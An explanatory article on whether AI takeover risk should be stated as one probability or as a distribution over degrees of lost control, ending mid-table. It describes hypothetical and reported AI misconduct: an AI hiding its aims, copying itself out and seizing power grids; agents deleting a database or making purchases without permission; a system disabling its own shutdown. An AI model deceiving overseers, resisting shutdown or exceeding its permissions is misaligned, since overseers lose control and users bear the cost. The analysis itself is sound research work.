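# AI takeover as a yes-or-no event or as a distribution over outcomes

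## What the question is

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to make the decisions that determine humanity's future, either against human wishes or without regard to them. Writers disagree about how complete this change must be to count as a takeover. People who estimate the risk usually give one probability for one event, such as a 10% chance that AI systems take over this century. An alternative is to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes that differ in how much control humans lose, from none to all, how long the loss lasts, and how much harm it does. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what the estimate is for and partly on facts about the future, above all whether a partial loss of control is likely.

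### Takeover and its neighbours

Three other terms overlap with takeover, and writers often swap one for another.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds the condition that no clear path to regaining control remains. Its definition covers cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them and cases in which people passively cede control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the passive form occurs when people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' judgement. Definitions vary a good deal, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that they could cover different ranges of outcomes.

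Most of these definitions concern control over the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people also care about control over other things, such as a reliable supply of food, and that they could lose that control if AI caused enough disruption, even if no AI system gained it. Humans can therefore lose control without a takeover.

Disempowerment is the broader condition in which humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not an AI system seizes it. It can be relative, when humans hold a smaller share of total influence, or absolute, when they can achieve less than before. If people grow richer and healthier while machines run nearly everything, they are disempowered in the relative sense but perhaps not in the absolute sense.

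Existential catastrophe is a term from the study of threats to humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 for cases where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Extinction meets this definition, but so does a permanent worldwide tyranny under which billions of people go on living. Philosophers have not agreed on one definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches, only one of which defines the term as human extinction.

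These terms can apply very differently to different scenarios. One scenario is a sudden seizure, in which a company lets an AI system run its AI research. The system hides its aims from its overseers, copies itself to computers elsewhere and gains control of the electricity and communications networks of several large countries. A week later, governments discover that they cannot shut it down.

Now suppose that no AI system disobeys anyone. Firms replace workers and then managers with AI, because firms that hold back go bankrupt. Governments draw revenue from automated industry and need citizens less and less as taxpayers, officials or soldiers. Ministers follow the advice of AI systems because it is usually better than their own. Thirty years on, elections still take place, but the winners can change very little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this kind of process "gradual disempowerment"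 and contrast it with abrupt takeover. They argue that AI weakens explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, and also weakens the tendency of institutions to serve human interests because they need people to function.

A historian could date the seizure to within a few days, but not the displacement. In the displacement's fifteenth year, two careful observers who agreed on every fact about who decides what might still disagree about whether a takeover had occurred, because they had different thresholds for what counts as one.

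### Distributions and thresholds

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on uncertain events, such as the number of rainy days next month. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each value the quantity can take, and these probabilities add up to 1. Let *L* be the amount of control and influence that humans lose to AI by some fixed date. *L* is hard to measure, but five rough degrees are enough for now. The figures below are invented and represent one person's beliefs.

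| Degree of loss | Probability | Probability of at least this much loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% |
| Slight | 15% | 30% |
| Serious | 7% | 15% |
| Near-total | 3% | 8% |
| Total | 5% | 5% |

The middle column is an outcome distribution. The right-hand column shows the same information as an exceedance curve, which gives, for each level of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. Engineers use these curves for floods and industrial accidents. According to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, the most common version is the FN curve, which plots 1 − *F*(*n*), the probability that more than *n* people die.

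A threshold turns this distribution into a yes-or-no event. Choose a degree of loss *t* and count as takeover every outcome in which *L* is at least *t*. Then

P(takeover) = P(*L* ≥ *t*),

which is a single entry in the right-hand column. If only total loss counts as takeover, the person in the example will report a risk of 5%. If near-total loss also counts, the figure is 8%, and if serious loss counts, it is 15%. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases.

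A single probability of takeover is already a probability distribution over two outcomes. With the threshold at near-total loss, the probabilities are 8% for "takeover" and 92% for "no takeover". The dispute is about how finely to divide the outcomes. The question is whether an estimate of P(*L* ≥ *t*) for one well-chosen *t* describes the risk well enough, or whether people should estimate the distribution of *L* across its whole range, along with how long each loss lasts and how much harm it does.

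### Three things that look like a distribution

Most of the probability ranges and charts in the debate over AI takeover are not distributions over degrees of loss. Uncertainty about which outcome will occur is different from uncertainty about the right probability for one event, and both are different from disagreement among experts.

The outcome would still be uncertain even if everybody knew the correct probabilities. A person who knows that a die is fair still cannot tell which face will come up. The table above describes this kind of uncertainty.

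Uncertainty about the probability of an outcome is different from expecting a partial outcome. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance of landing heads. Her probability for heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.255, or 25.5%. She is very unsure of the coin's bias, but she does not expect it to land partly heads. With AI, this uncertainty about the probability is large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that published estimates of existential risk from AI are not based on any validated model or method. Their two main reasons are that there is no suitable class of similar past events from which to infer a rate, and no theory good enough to deduce one. If they are right, their criticism weakens a finely divided distribution at least as much as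 a single probability of takeover, since the distribution requires more numbers from the same limited evidence.

When experts give different probabilities for an AI takeover, the spread of their answers shows how much they disagree about its likelihood, not how severe it might be. For example, a panel of forecasters might give estimates from 1% to 50% for the event "by 2100 AI systems control every government on Earth". A reader who sees these estimates on a chart may mistake them for a range of outcomes, from mild takeovers to severe ones, but the horizontal axis shows only probability. The forecaster who answers 1% thinks that a complete takeover is very unlikely; she has not predicted that AI systems will take over 1% of the world's governments. The estimates are compatible with every forecaster believing that humans will either keep all their governments or lose all of them, and also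 with every forecaster expecting AI systems to end up controlling about half, because nobody asked the panel about anything in between.

Real surveys show wide disagreement of this kind. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses one in which a quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Such results do not supply the distribution over outcomes that critics of the single number want, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did.

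Even if every forecaster on the panel put the probability of AI takeover at 10%, the remaining 90% could consist of worlds in which humans lose nothing, or of worlds in which AI systems control every government but one.

### One number, several events

The best-known single number in this field is P(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which relies on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. The term circulated mainly among people who worked on AI risk until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. In October, Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

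Public estimates of AI risk have not all referred to the same thing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, Hinton's has none as Axios gives it, and Amodei's phrase could include many futures in which nobody dies.

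In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King complained that people used the term to mean several different things: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas), or that we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, which far exceeds those abilities. The last two are conditional probabilities, and the condition can change the number a great deal. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that humanity has a 40% chance of dying as a result if it does, can consistently report either 40%, which assumes AGI arrives, or 20%, which doesn't.

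People also use "doom" for different outcomes. Suppose three people each report a P(doom) of 10%. One means that AI kills everyone. Another means that people live on but permanently lose their say over the future. The third means that the future turns out much worse than it could have been, perhaps because a small group uses AI to hold on to power for good. Published definitions vary about as much. EleutherAI, a research group, treats P(doom) as the probability of AI takeover. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", elsewhere short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. By contrast, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes strong permanent disempowerment, which many people would not call doom. A consistent person must give a broader event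 at least as high a probability as a narrower one it includes, so different definitions alone may explain part of the gap between two published figures.

A commenter on King's post made up a dialogue that shows how bad the confusion can get. Alice gives a P(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives about 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone. Bob also puts disempowerment at 95% but is willing to accept it in order to build AI. Alice hears only his 5% and concludes that he thinks disempowerment unlikely. They agree almost entirely about what will happen and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but they can't tell either from the P(doom) figures they exchanged.

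Human choices add another ambiguity. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)* distinguishes the probability that a bad outcome will happen from the probability that it is already inevitable, a meaning "doomed" also suggests. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objected that p(doom) is not conditional on anything people do about the risk. An estimate conditional on effective worldwide regulation might be far lower than one conditional on no response.

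### The two positions

Defenders of the yes-or-no framing can accept all these complaints, blame the wording, and adopt King's remedy of saying exactly which event one means. They also argue that an AI system able to take a large part of human control could probably take the rest, and that a system unable to do so would probably be stopped, so most of the probability lies close to no loss or close to total loss. *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that some people do see the future this way, as "extinction or bliss". If they are right, one probability leaves out very little. It is also easier to state, check against events and use than a distribution. Gowers, for instance, estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a one-line calculation because the loss is fixed at everybody alive.

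Advocates of an outcome distribution hold that losses of control and influence differ in size, duration and harm, and that a yes-or-no event puts very different futures under one label. Their natural example is the slow displacement described above, which might halt at any stage. They can appeal to established practice in the study of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets", which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* restates as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. On this definition, a yes-or-no estimate is the special case with two scenarios, and its users ought to explain why two are enough. One commenter on King's post had already proposed estimating the probability of a given fall in world population, economic output or an index of democracy, and the probability that each stays below its earlier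 peak for a given length of time.

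## Measuring control and influence by degree

The earlier table lists five degrees of loss, from none to total, without specifying what humans would lose. It could be the ability to get what they want, their share of the world's income, or their say in the most important decisions. The same future can be a severe loss by one of these measures and no loss by another.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

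Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is any state of the world that someone wants. The goal must not be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because she could not win reliably.

On this account, a person or group needs four things to be in control, and each can be partly missing. One is the ability to set and change goals. A parliament deadlocked over a single bill has lost this ability in one area only. A driver who refuses to leave a blocked route to the airport can still set goals but can't change them.

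People also need a working control loop, which means sensing the state of the world, deciding, acting, and sensing again. A heating system with a thermostat does this for a room. If a bus company plans its routes using data from its phone app, the loop may work for most passengers but fail for older people who don't use the app.

"Requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means that a system has enough capacity to cope with disturbances from its environment. Heating that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. AI can cause this kind of failure just by adding to the load, for instance when courts receive more fabricated evidence than they can check. A system may also have capacity that it won't use in practice, as when a regulator has the legal power to switch off an AI system but would never dare to do so.

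Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. When Air Canada's chatbot gave discounts that went against company policy, the airline lost control of one small matter but continued to operate.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also expresses control as a function that takes a goal and a system for pursuing it and returns yes or no. The answer for any single goal depends on how much reliability someone decides is enough. Control can still vary by degree because people have many goals and may control some but not others. An obvious way to measure it would be to count the goals for which the function returns yes.

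Such a count depends heavily on how high-level the goals are. A shepherd with a dog can move the flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company can deliver parcels on time without deciding when each driver brakes. Controlling the details can even reduce control over broader goals, as when managers dictate so much to their researchers that the research gets worse. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operating theatres gives up control of the timetable but may treat more patients as a result. A measure that treated every delegated task as a loss of control would show a decline even if the hospital had become better at treating patients.

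Measures of control also depend on whose goals are counted. If a government uses AI to watch its citizens, officials can achieve more of their goals and citizens fewer. Whether humans have lost control then depends on whether "humans" means the officials, the average person, or humanity acting as a group. A distribution over "human control" that doesn't specify this is ambiguous in the same way as a P(doom) that doesn't define "doom".

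### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes forms of disempowerment by the kind of power involved. Domination occurs when AI systems illegitimately hold power over humans, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. Bales includes illegitimacy in the definition because a good basketball coach has power over the team without disempowering anyone. Incapacitation concerns the power to carry out a wide range of actions. People are incapacitated when they lose the part of this power that they need to build a good life, such as the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence by humanity as a whole over the decisions that shape civilisation.

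Illegitimate power over another party always comes at that party's expense, but one party can gain power to do things without others losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and her patients can also do more than before. AI could therefore become powerful without humans becoming powerless. Bales argues that getting from powerful AI to powerless humans requires further premises, such as that some AI systems will have goals so open-ended that no amount of resources satisfies them.

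These losses can occur separately. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans are then disenfranchised, since they have no say in most of what civilisation becomes, but nobody orders them about and their daily lives are intact, so they are neither dominated nor incapacitated.

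An AI system with a limited goal could dominate people without steering civilisation, which it would have little reason to do. If it needed human labour, it might become rich and hire people on terms that left them comfortable. Whether this counts as domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales favours a strict view, on which power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On a looser view, the power is legitimate if the person does in fact benefit.

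Incapacitation does not require domination either. AI systems could take the land, energy and materials that people live on without giving anyone an order. A single system that took nearly everything would also deprive humans of their influence over civilisation. But Bales notes that many systems that each consume little might together use up what people need, as locusts strip a field, and these systems need not be steering civilisation.

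Power can also exist without being used. AI systems that ran the armed forces and the economy could control people even if they never did, much as a master has power over a slave even if he never gives an order. A measure based only on observed events, such as orders given and resources taken, would be zero until the systems used this power.

Bales assumes that AI systems gain a great deal of power and asks what would follow, though he guesses that they won't seek it insatiably. He doesn't assign probabilities, but his analysis shows that the most radical losses depend on the strongest assumptions about AI. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still think a milder loss is likely, but she can't express that view with a single probability of takeover.

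### Shares and amounts

Humans could be disempowered in relative terms and still gain in absolute terms. Suppose they command all of the world's output today, 100 units, and AI then raises output to 1,000 units, of which humans command 20%. Their share has fallen by four fifths, but they now command 200 units, twice as much as before.

If humans start with all output and end up with a share *s* after it has grown by a factor *G*, they have *s* × *G* times what they started with. At a share of 20%, they break even when output grows fivefold. If output grows tenfold and their share falls to 5%, they end up with half of what they had. Whether people gain or lose in absolute terms therefore depends on both their share and how much output grows.

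*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes both relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people grow richer by owning capital or by receiving government redistribution or a basic income, while less and less economic activity is related to what they want. In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

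The arithmetic above does not account for the possibility of being outbid. The 200 units are worth twice the original 100 only at average prices. If land and energy become five times more expensive relative to everything else, 200 units will buy two fifths of the land and energy that 100 units bought before, even if entertainment has become almost free. A fall in relative share can therefore cause an absolute loss wherever people and AI systems compete for something scarce. The outcomes of elections and wars also depend on relative strength, so a group can lose them even while its absolute strength grows every year.

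Relative loss also occurs outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now have better tools and a wider reach than earlier generations did, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison covers only the present, since these peoples had earlier suffered vast absolute losses. Unlike economic output, which can be added up in dollars, some kinds of influence have no natural unit. There is no agreed way, for example, to calculate what percentage of a culture a group controls.

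### Income, resources and decisions

Income is the easiest candidate measure to observe. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product in the United States for over a century. A steep fall in that share would suggest that the economy depended less on human work, which would leave people with little bargaining power. But labour's share doesn't measure total human income, because most of the rest goes to owners of capital, who are also human. If AI did all the work and humans owned all the AI, labour's share would be zero even though humans received 100% of income. That total would not show whether a few thousand people received nearly all of it.

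Measuring who holds resources such as land, energy, computing power and factories comes closer to measuring what people could do if they chose, since these resources help with almost any aim. But people can legally own resources without directing how they are used. Suppose the members of a pension fund own shares in a thousand companies. An AI system chooses the shares and casts the votes at annual meetings, and the companies' managers rely on AI systems to decide whom to hire and what to build. A measure based on ownership would show no loss of human control, even though hardly any human has chosen what the assets do. It would be more informative to know whether the members could redirect the assets if they wanted to, and whether they would understand enough to know that they wanted to.

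Measuring control by share of resources can also exaggerate a loss. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so in Bales's galactic case, humanity would score almost zero if it kept one solar system, even if it were flourishing.

The share of consequential decisions that humans make seems the most direct measure of takeover, but it is also the hardest to compute, because it requires defining what counts as one decision and weighting each decision by its consequences. If a person decides to open a parcel depot and an AI system then makes a million routing decisions in a day, an unweighted count would give the person about one millionth of the influence.

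It is no easier to tell who makes a decision. A minister who signs whatever her AI adviser recommends still formally makes the decision. An auditor could count how often she departs from the advice, but if the advice is excellent, she would seldom depart from it even if she were entirely free to. Her control depends on whether the outcome would have been different if she had wanted something else, and her past decisions may provide little evidence of that. Even this test fails if the AI system has shaped what she wants. Bales does not classify such indirect influence as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

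### Power in bits

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, have turned questions like "what if she had wanted something else?" into formal measures. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one called "empowerment", the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting states of the world. This is roughly how much information the agent can send into its own future by choosing what to do. Someone with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

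That measure makes no reference to goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could achieve. The power of a human *h* when the world is in state *s* is

*W*ₕ(*s*) = log₂ Σ *V*ₕ(*s*, *g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal *g* that the person might have. *V*ₕ(*s*, *g*) is, roughly, the probability that she would achieve *g* if it were her goal, given her mistakes, her limited knowledge, what other people do and what the AI system does. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and the usual choice is 2. It makes unreliable achievements count for less.

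If a person can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty, the sum is 8 and she has 3 bits of power. If her chance of achieving each goal drops to 50%, each term is 0.5² = 0.25, the sum is 2, and she has 1 bit. She would also have 1 bit if six of the goals became impossible and the other two stayed certain. The formula measures lost options and lost reliability on the same scale, which fits the definition of control as reliably achieving the goals one sets.

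*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the same logarithmic form from axioms. One requires that a person's power in two unconnected situations add up. Another requires that her power grow when capability shifts from a goal she is less likely to achieve to one she is more likely to achieve. The derivation does not cover the formula for the capability to attain a single goal, which the paper describes as a pragmatic choice.

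Both papers cautiously propose the measure as something for AI systems to maximise. It could mislead if used to measure human influence. It counts every possible goal equally, so a person who can choose among 1,024 flavours of ice cream may have 10 bits, while a citizen who can decide whether her country goes to war has 1. Whoever draws up the set of goals can also change the results by dividing it more or less finely.

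The probabilities also take the AI system's behaviour as given. If the system will do anything a person wants, she scores as high as someone who can do it all herself. The system's unused power to dominate, which Bales counts as a loss, therefore does not lower the score. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting for this by assuming a small chance that the system will begin to act at random or even to minimise human power.

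In their analysis of simple models, an AI system that tries to increase human power will usually let people pause it, but it will disable a button that destroys it, because people can achieve more with its help than without. Humans then have one fewer way to stop the system, yet their score has gone up. In another case, the system does research whose results only it can understand, and so gains more power than the people it serves. The score does not fall, because it measures people's absolute power, which has still risen. The system might also raise the score by giving people false beliefs about one another, if those beliefs helped them to coordinate.

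The experimental evidence is slight. In all five training runs in the 2025 paper, a simulated robot on a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated human could reach more of the grid. Calculating *W* for a real society would require a model of what each person could achieve under every goal they might have.

A measure of humanity's power must also combine many people's power into one figure, which requires a judgement about inequality. Heitzig and Potham give the combined power of a group as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where *I* is each person's power in bits and the sum runs over people. The larger ξ (xi) is, the more the result depends on whoever has the least power. The table below applies their formula to two imaginary societies of two people each.

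| Value of ξ | Both people have 3 bits | One has 7 bits, the other has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.69 |

The equal society has far more combined power when ξ is 1, but the unequal society has slightly more when ξ is 0.1, even though each person's power is the same in both rows. If AI made a small group of people enormously capable and left everyone else helpless, the choice of ξ could determine whether we count that as a gain or a loss for humanity.

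Heitzig and Potham then combine power across time, and finally across possible futures to account for risk, with another parameter for each step. The final step reduces all the possible futures to one number. A forecaster who wanted a distribution over outcomes would skip that step and assign a probability to each future's total instead.

### Futures that have no ranking

If influence has several dimensions, there may be no single quantity *L* for a distribution to describe. Compare the galactic case with a future in which human governments still make every major decision, but disruption caused by AI has left billions of people poor. Humans have less influence over civilisation in the galactic case and worse lives in the impoverished one, so neither future is the greater loss on both counts. Such outcomes are partially ordered, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. Nobody can draw an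 exceedance curve for them, because "at least this much loss" has no meaning for a pair without a ranking. Similarly, Bales avoids calling power zero-sum partly because the term would require a common measure for adding up gains and losses.

Futures become harder to rank as the number of measures grows. If the scores on *d* measures were independent of one another, the chance that one of two random futures was worse than the other on every measure would be 1 in 2^(*d*−1), which is a half for two measures, a quarter for three and a sixteenth for five. Real measures are probably correlated, since people who lose their resources tend to lose their say as well, so more pairs could be ranked than under independence. A future in which humans lose nothing ranks above all the others, and one in which they lose everything on every measure ranks below them. The difficulty is in ranking partial losses,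 which are the main reason for wanting an outcome distribution.

Treating takeover as a yes-or-no event avoids part of this difficulty, because it requires deciding which futures count as takeover but not ranking the futures within each group. Someone still has to decide whether the galactic and impoverished cases each count.

Advocates of an outcome distribution can reply that they don't need a single scale. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each combination of scores on several measures, without combining the measures into one. Here is one person's joint distribution over two measures, with invented figures.

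| | People can achieve at least as much as before | People can achieve less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Humans make most consequential decisions | 78% | 4% |
| AI systems make most consequential decisions | 12% | 6% |

She gives an 18% chance that AI systems will make most of the important decisions and a 10% chance that people will be able to achieve less. She did not have to say whether the future with a probability of 12% is better or worse than the one with a probability of 4%. The table also holds more information than separate distributions for the two measures would, because with totals of 18% and 10%, the chance of both losses together could be anything from 0% to 10%.

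This reply requires a forecaster to estimate many more probabilities from the same limited evidence. One measure with five degrees of loss requires five probabilities, but three such measures have 125 possible combinations, and five have 3,125. She could reduce the work by assuming that a few underlying causes drive all the measures, but her answers would then depend on that assumption.

A joint distribution also doesn't determine which policy is preferable. Suppose that strict limits on AI would cut the 18% in the example to 12% but raise the 10% to 13%, because people would forgo some useful technology. The person in the example could describe this trade-off exactly and still not know whether to support the limits. To decide, she would have to weigh influence over decisions against the ability to achieve things, a judgement she could postpone while using the joint distribution. She could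 avoid it only if a policy reduced the losses on both measures, or if it was better under every weighting she considered reasonable.

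## Severity scales, thresholds and what a single cut loses

Once people have chosen what to measure, they still have to decide how much loss counts. They can sort outcomes into several classes by severity, or pick one level and count everything above it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted published scenarios into three classes by the damage they would do.

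### A scale measured in dollars

The team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. For six of these they used existing estimates for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculations.

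Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve failures of critical infrastructure, and the rest are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is unfolding. This includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. If an AI system released a virus, for example, shutting down the system would not end the outbreak. The difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards does not affect persistence.

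They used damage in dollars, *D*, as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Damage of $1 scores 0, and damage of $550 trillion, the figure for the worst scenarios, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points.

| Class | Damage | Score | Scenarios out of 12 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below $1.4 billion | Below 62 | 0 | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
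| Bounded loss of control | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 62 to nearly 100 | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe | About 100 | 4 | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this to $1.4 billion for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the same assessment used a threshold of $100 million. Adjusted the same way, that threshold would put the boundary at 55, so the boundary's position depends on which kind of disaster one compares AI with. For the upper boundary, Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe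 in the literature and drew the line for illustration.

A logarithmic scale fits events of such different sizes on one graph, but it is easy to misread. The midpoint, 50, represents only about $23 million, while half of the maximum damage, $275 trillion, scores 98. The scores also can't be averaged as if they were amounts of harm. Equal chances of 0 and 100 give an average score of 50, but the average damage is $275 trillion, over ten million times what a score of 50 represents. The dollar amounts themselves are doubtful at the top of the scale, because $550 trillion for extinction is less than $70,000 for each person alive.

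The two axes also hold less information than they appear to. Stix and colleagues used one damage estimate for both because the scenarios gave too little detail about persistence to estimate it separately. A blackout that cost $50 billion in a week would therefore be plotted at the same point as sabotage that cost $50 billion over ten years, although the sabotage was much harder to stop.

Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. Their scale therefore doesn't cover the slow displacement of human workers and officials, the standard example of a partial loss. This displacement might even raise economic output, in which case an estimate of economic damage could be zero or negative.

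None of the 12 scenarios costs less than $30 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not refer to events below their $1.4 billion line. The lack of smaller scenarios may reflect the literature more than the concept, because people who write about AI disasters tend to choose large ones, and the graph includes only scenarios specific enough for their cost to be estimated. The team acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

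Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any scenario is. Eight of the 12 are bounded, but that count reflects only what people have written about, not the chance that a loss of control would be bounded. Turning the scale into an outcome distribution would require adding probabilities, most of which would fall in the bounded class. That class is very wide. If existential catastrophe begins at $550 trillion, the largest bounded loss is nearly 400,000 times the smallest. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide the class more finely.

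### Where official definitions draw the line

Definitions written for governments and AI developers mostly use a single cut, but they put it in very different places. Developers can adopt the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who do must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Stix and colleagues.

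Read literally, the definition covers some very small events. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked OpenAI's shopping agent to find the cheapest option, and it bought the goods without permission, at a cost of $31. This meets the definition because the user failed to direct the agent reliably. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant to include such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. That reading is reasonable, but it adds a second threshold that the definition does not contain.

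Some researchers set the threshold just as low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, although the paper examines only systems that seek power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its safeguards technically qualifies. It says the early literature treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The paper instead treats it as a matter of degree, and points to a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

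The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts prepares for governments, has always used a much higher threshold. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control at enormous expense. The 2026 edition explicitly includes those cases, because it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

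The new wording groups losses of control that are costly to reverse with those that are impossible to reverse, though the two differ greatly in how long they last. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition but bases its own taxonomy on that difference, because responders can plan a recovery only for the first kind. It also notes that a permanent loss can be less severe than extinction, a combination that Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show.

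California is one of two American states that have set thresholds in numbers. Its Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is one trained with a very large amount of computing power. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or by evading the control of its developer or user.

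California sets a far lower threshold for reporting. Developers must tell the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, if loss of control of a frontier model causes a single death or bodily injury. A legislature may reasonably want a low threshold for gathering information and a high one for the dangers companies must plan against. Each duty needs a clear threshold so that a company can tell whether it applies.

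The bill to amend New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, has the same two cuts and gives developers 72 hours to report. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it brings some key definitions into line with California's.

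Both states lowered the threshold for the number of victims while the bills were under discussion. An early California State Assembly analysis put it at more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported 100 or more for New York's original bill. An accident that seriously injured 70 people would have been below the threshold in those versions but is above it in the later ones.

$1 billion scores 61 on the formula Stix and colleagues use, almost the same as their lower boundary. The similarity is partly superficial, because the state laws count property damage and the team counted all economic losses.

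Official definitions also disagree about which events count as serious. The table below applies four of the conditions, read literally, to imaginary and real events.

| Event | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Loss of control kills or injures someone |
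|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent spends $31 without permission | Yes | No | No | No |
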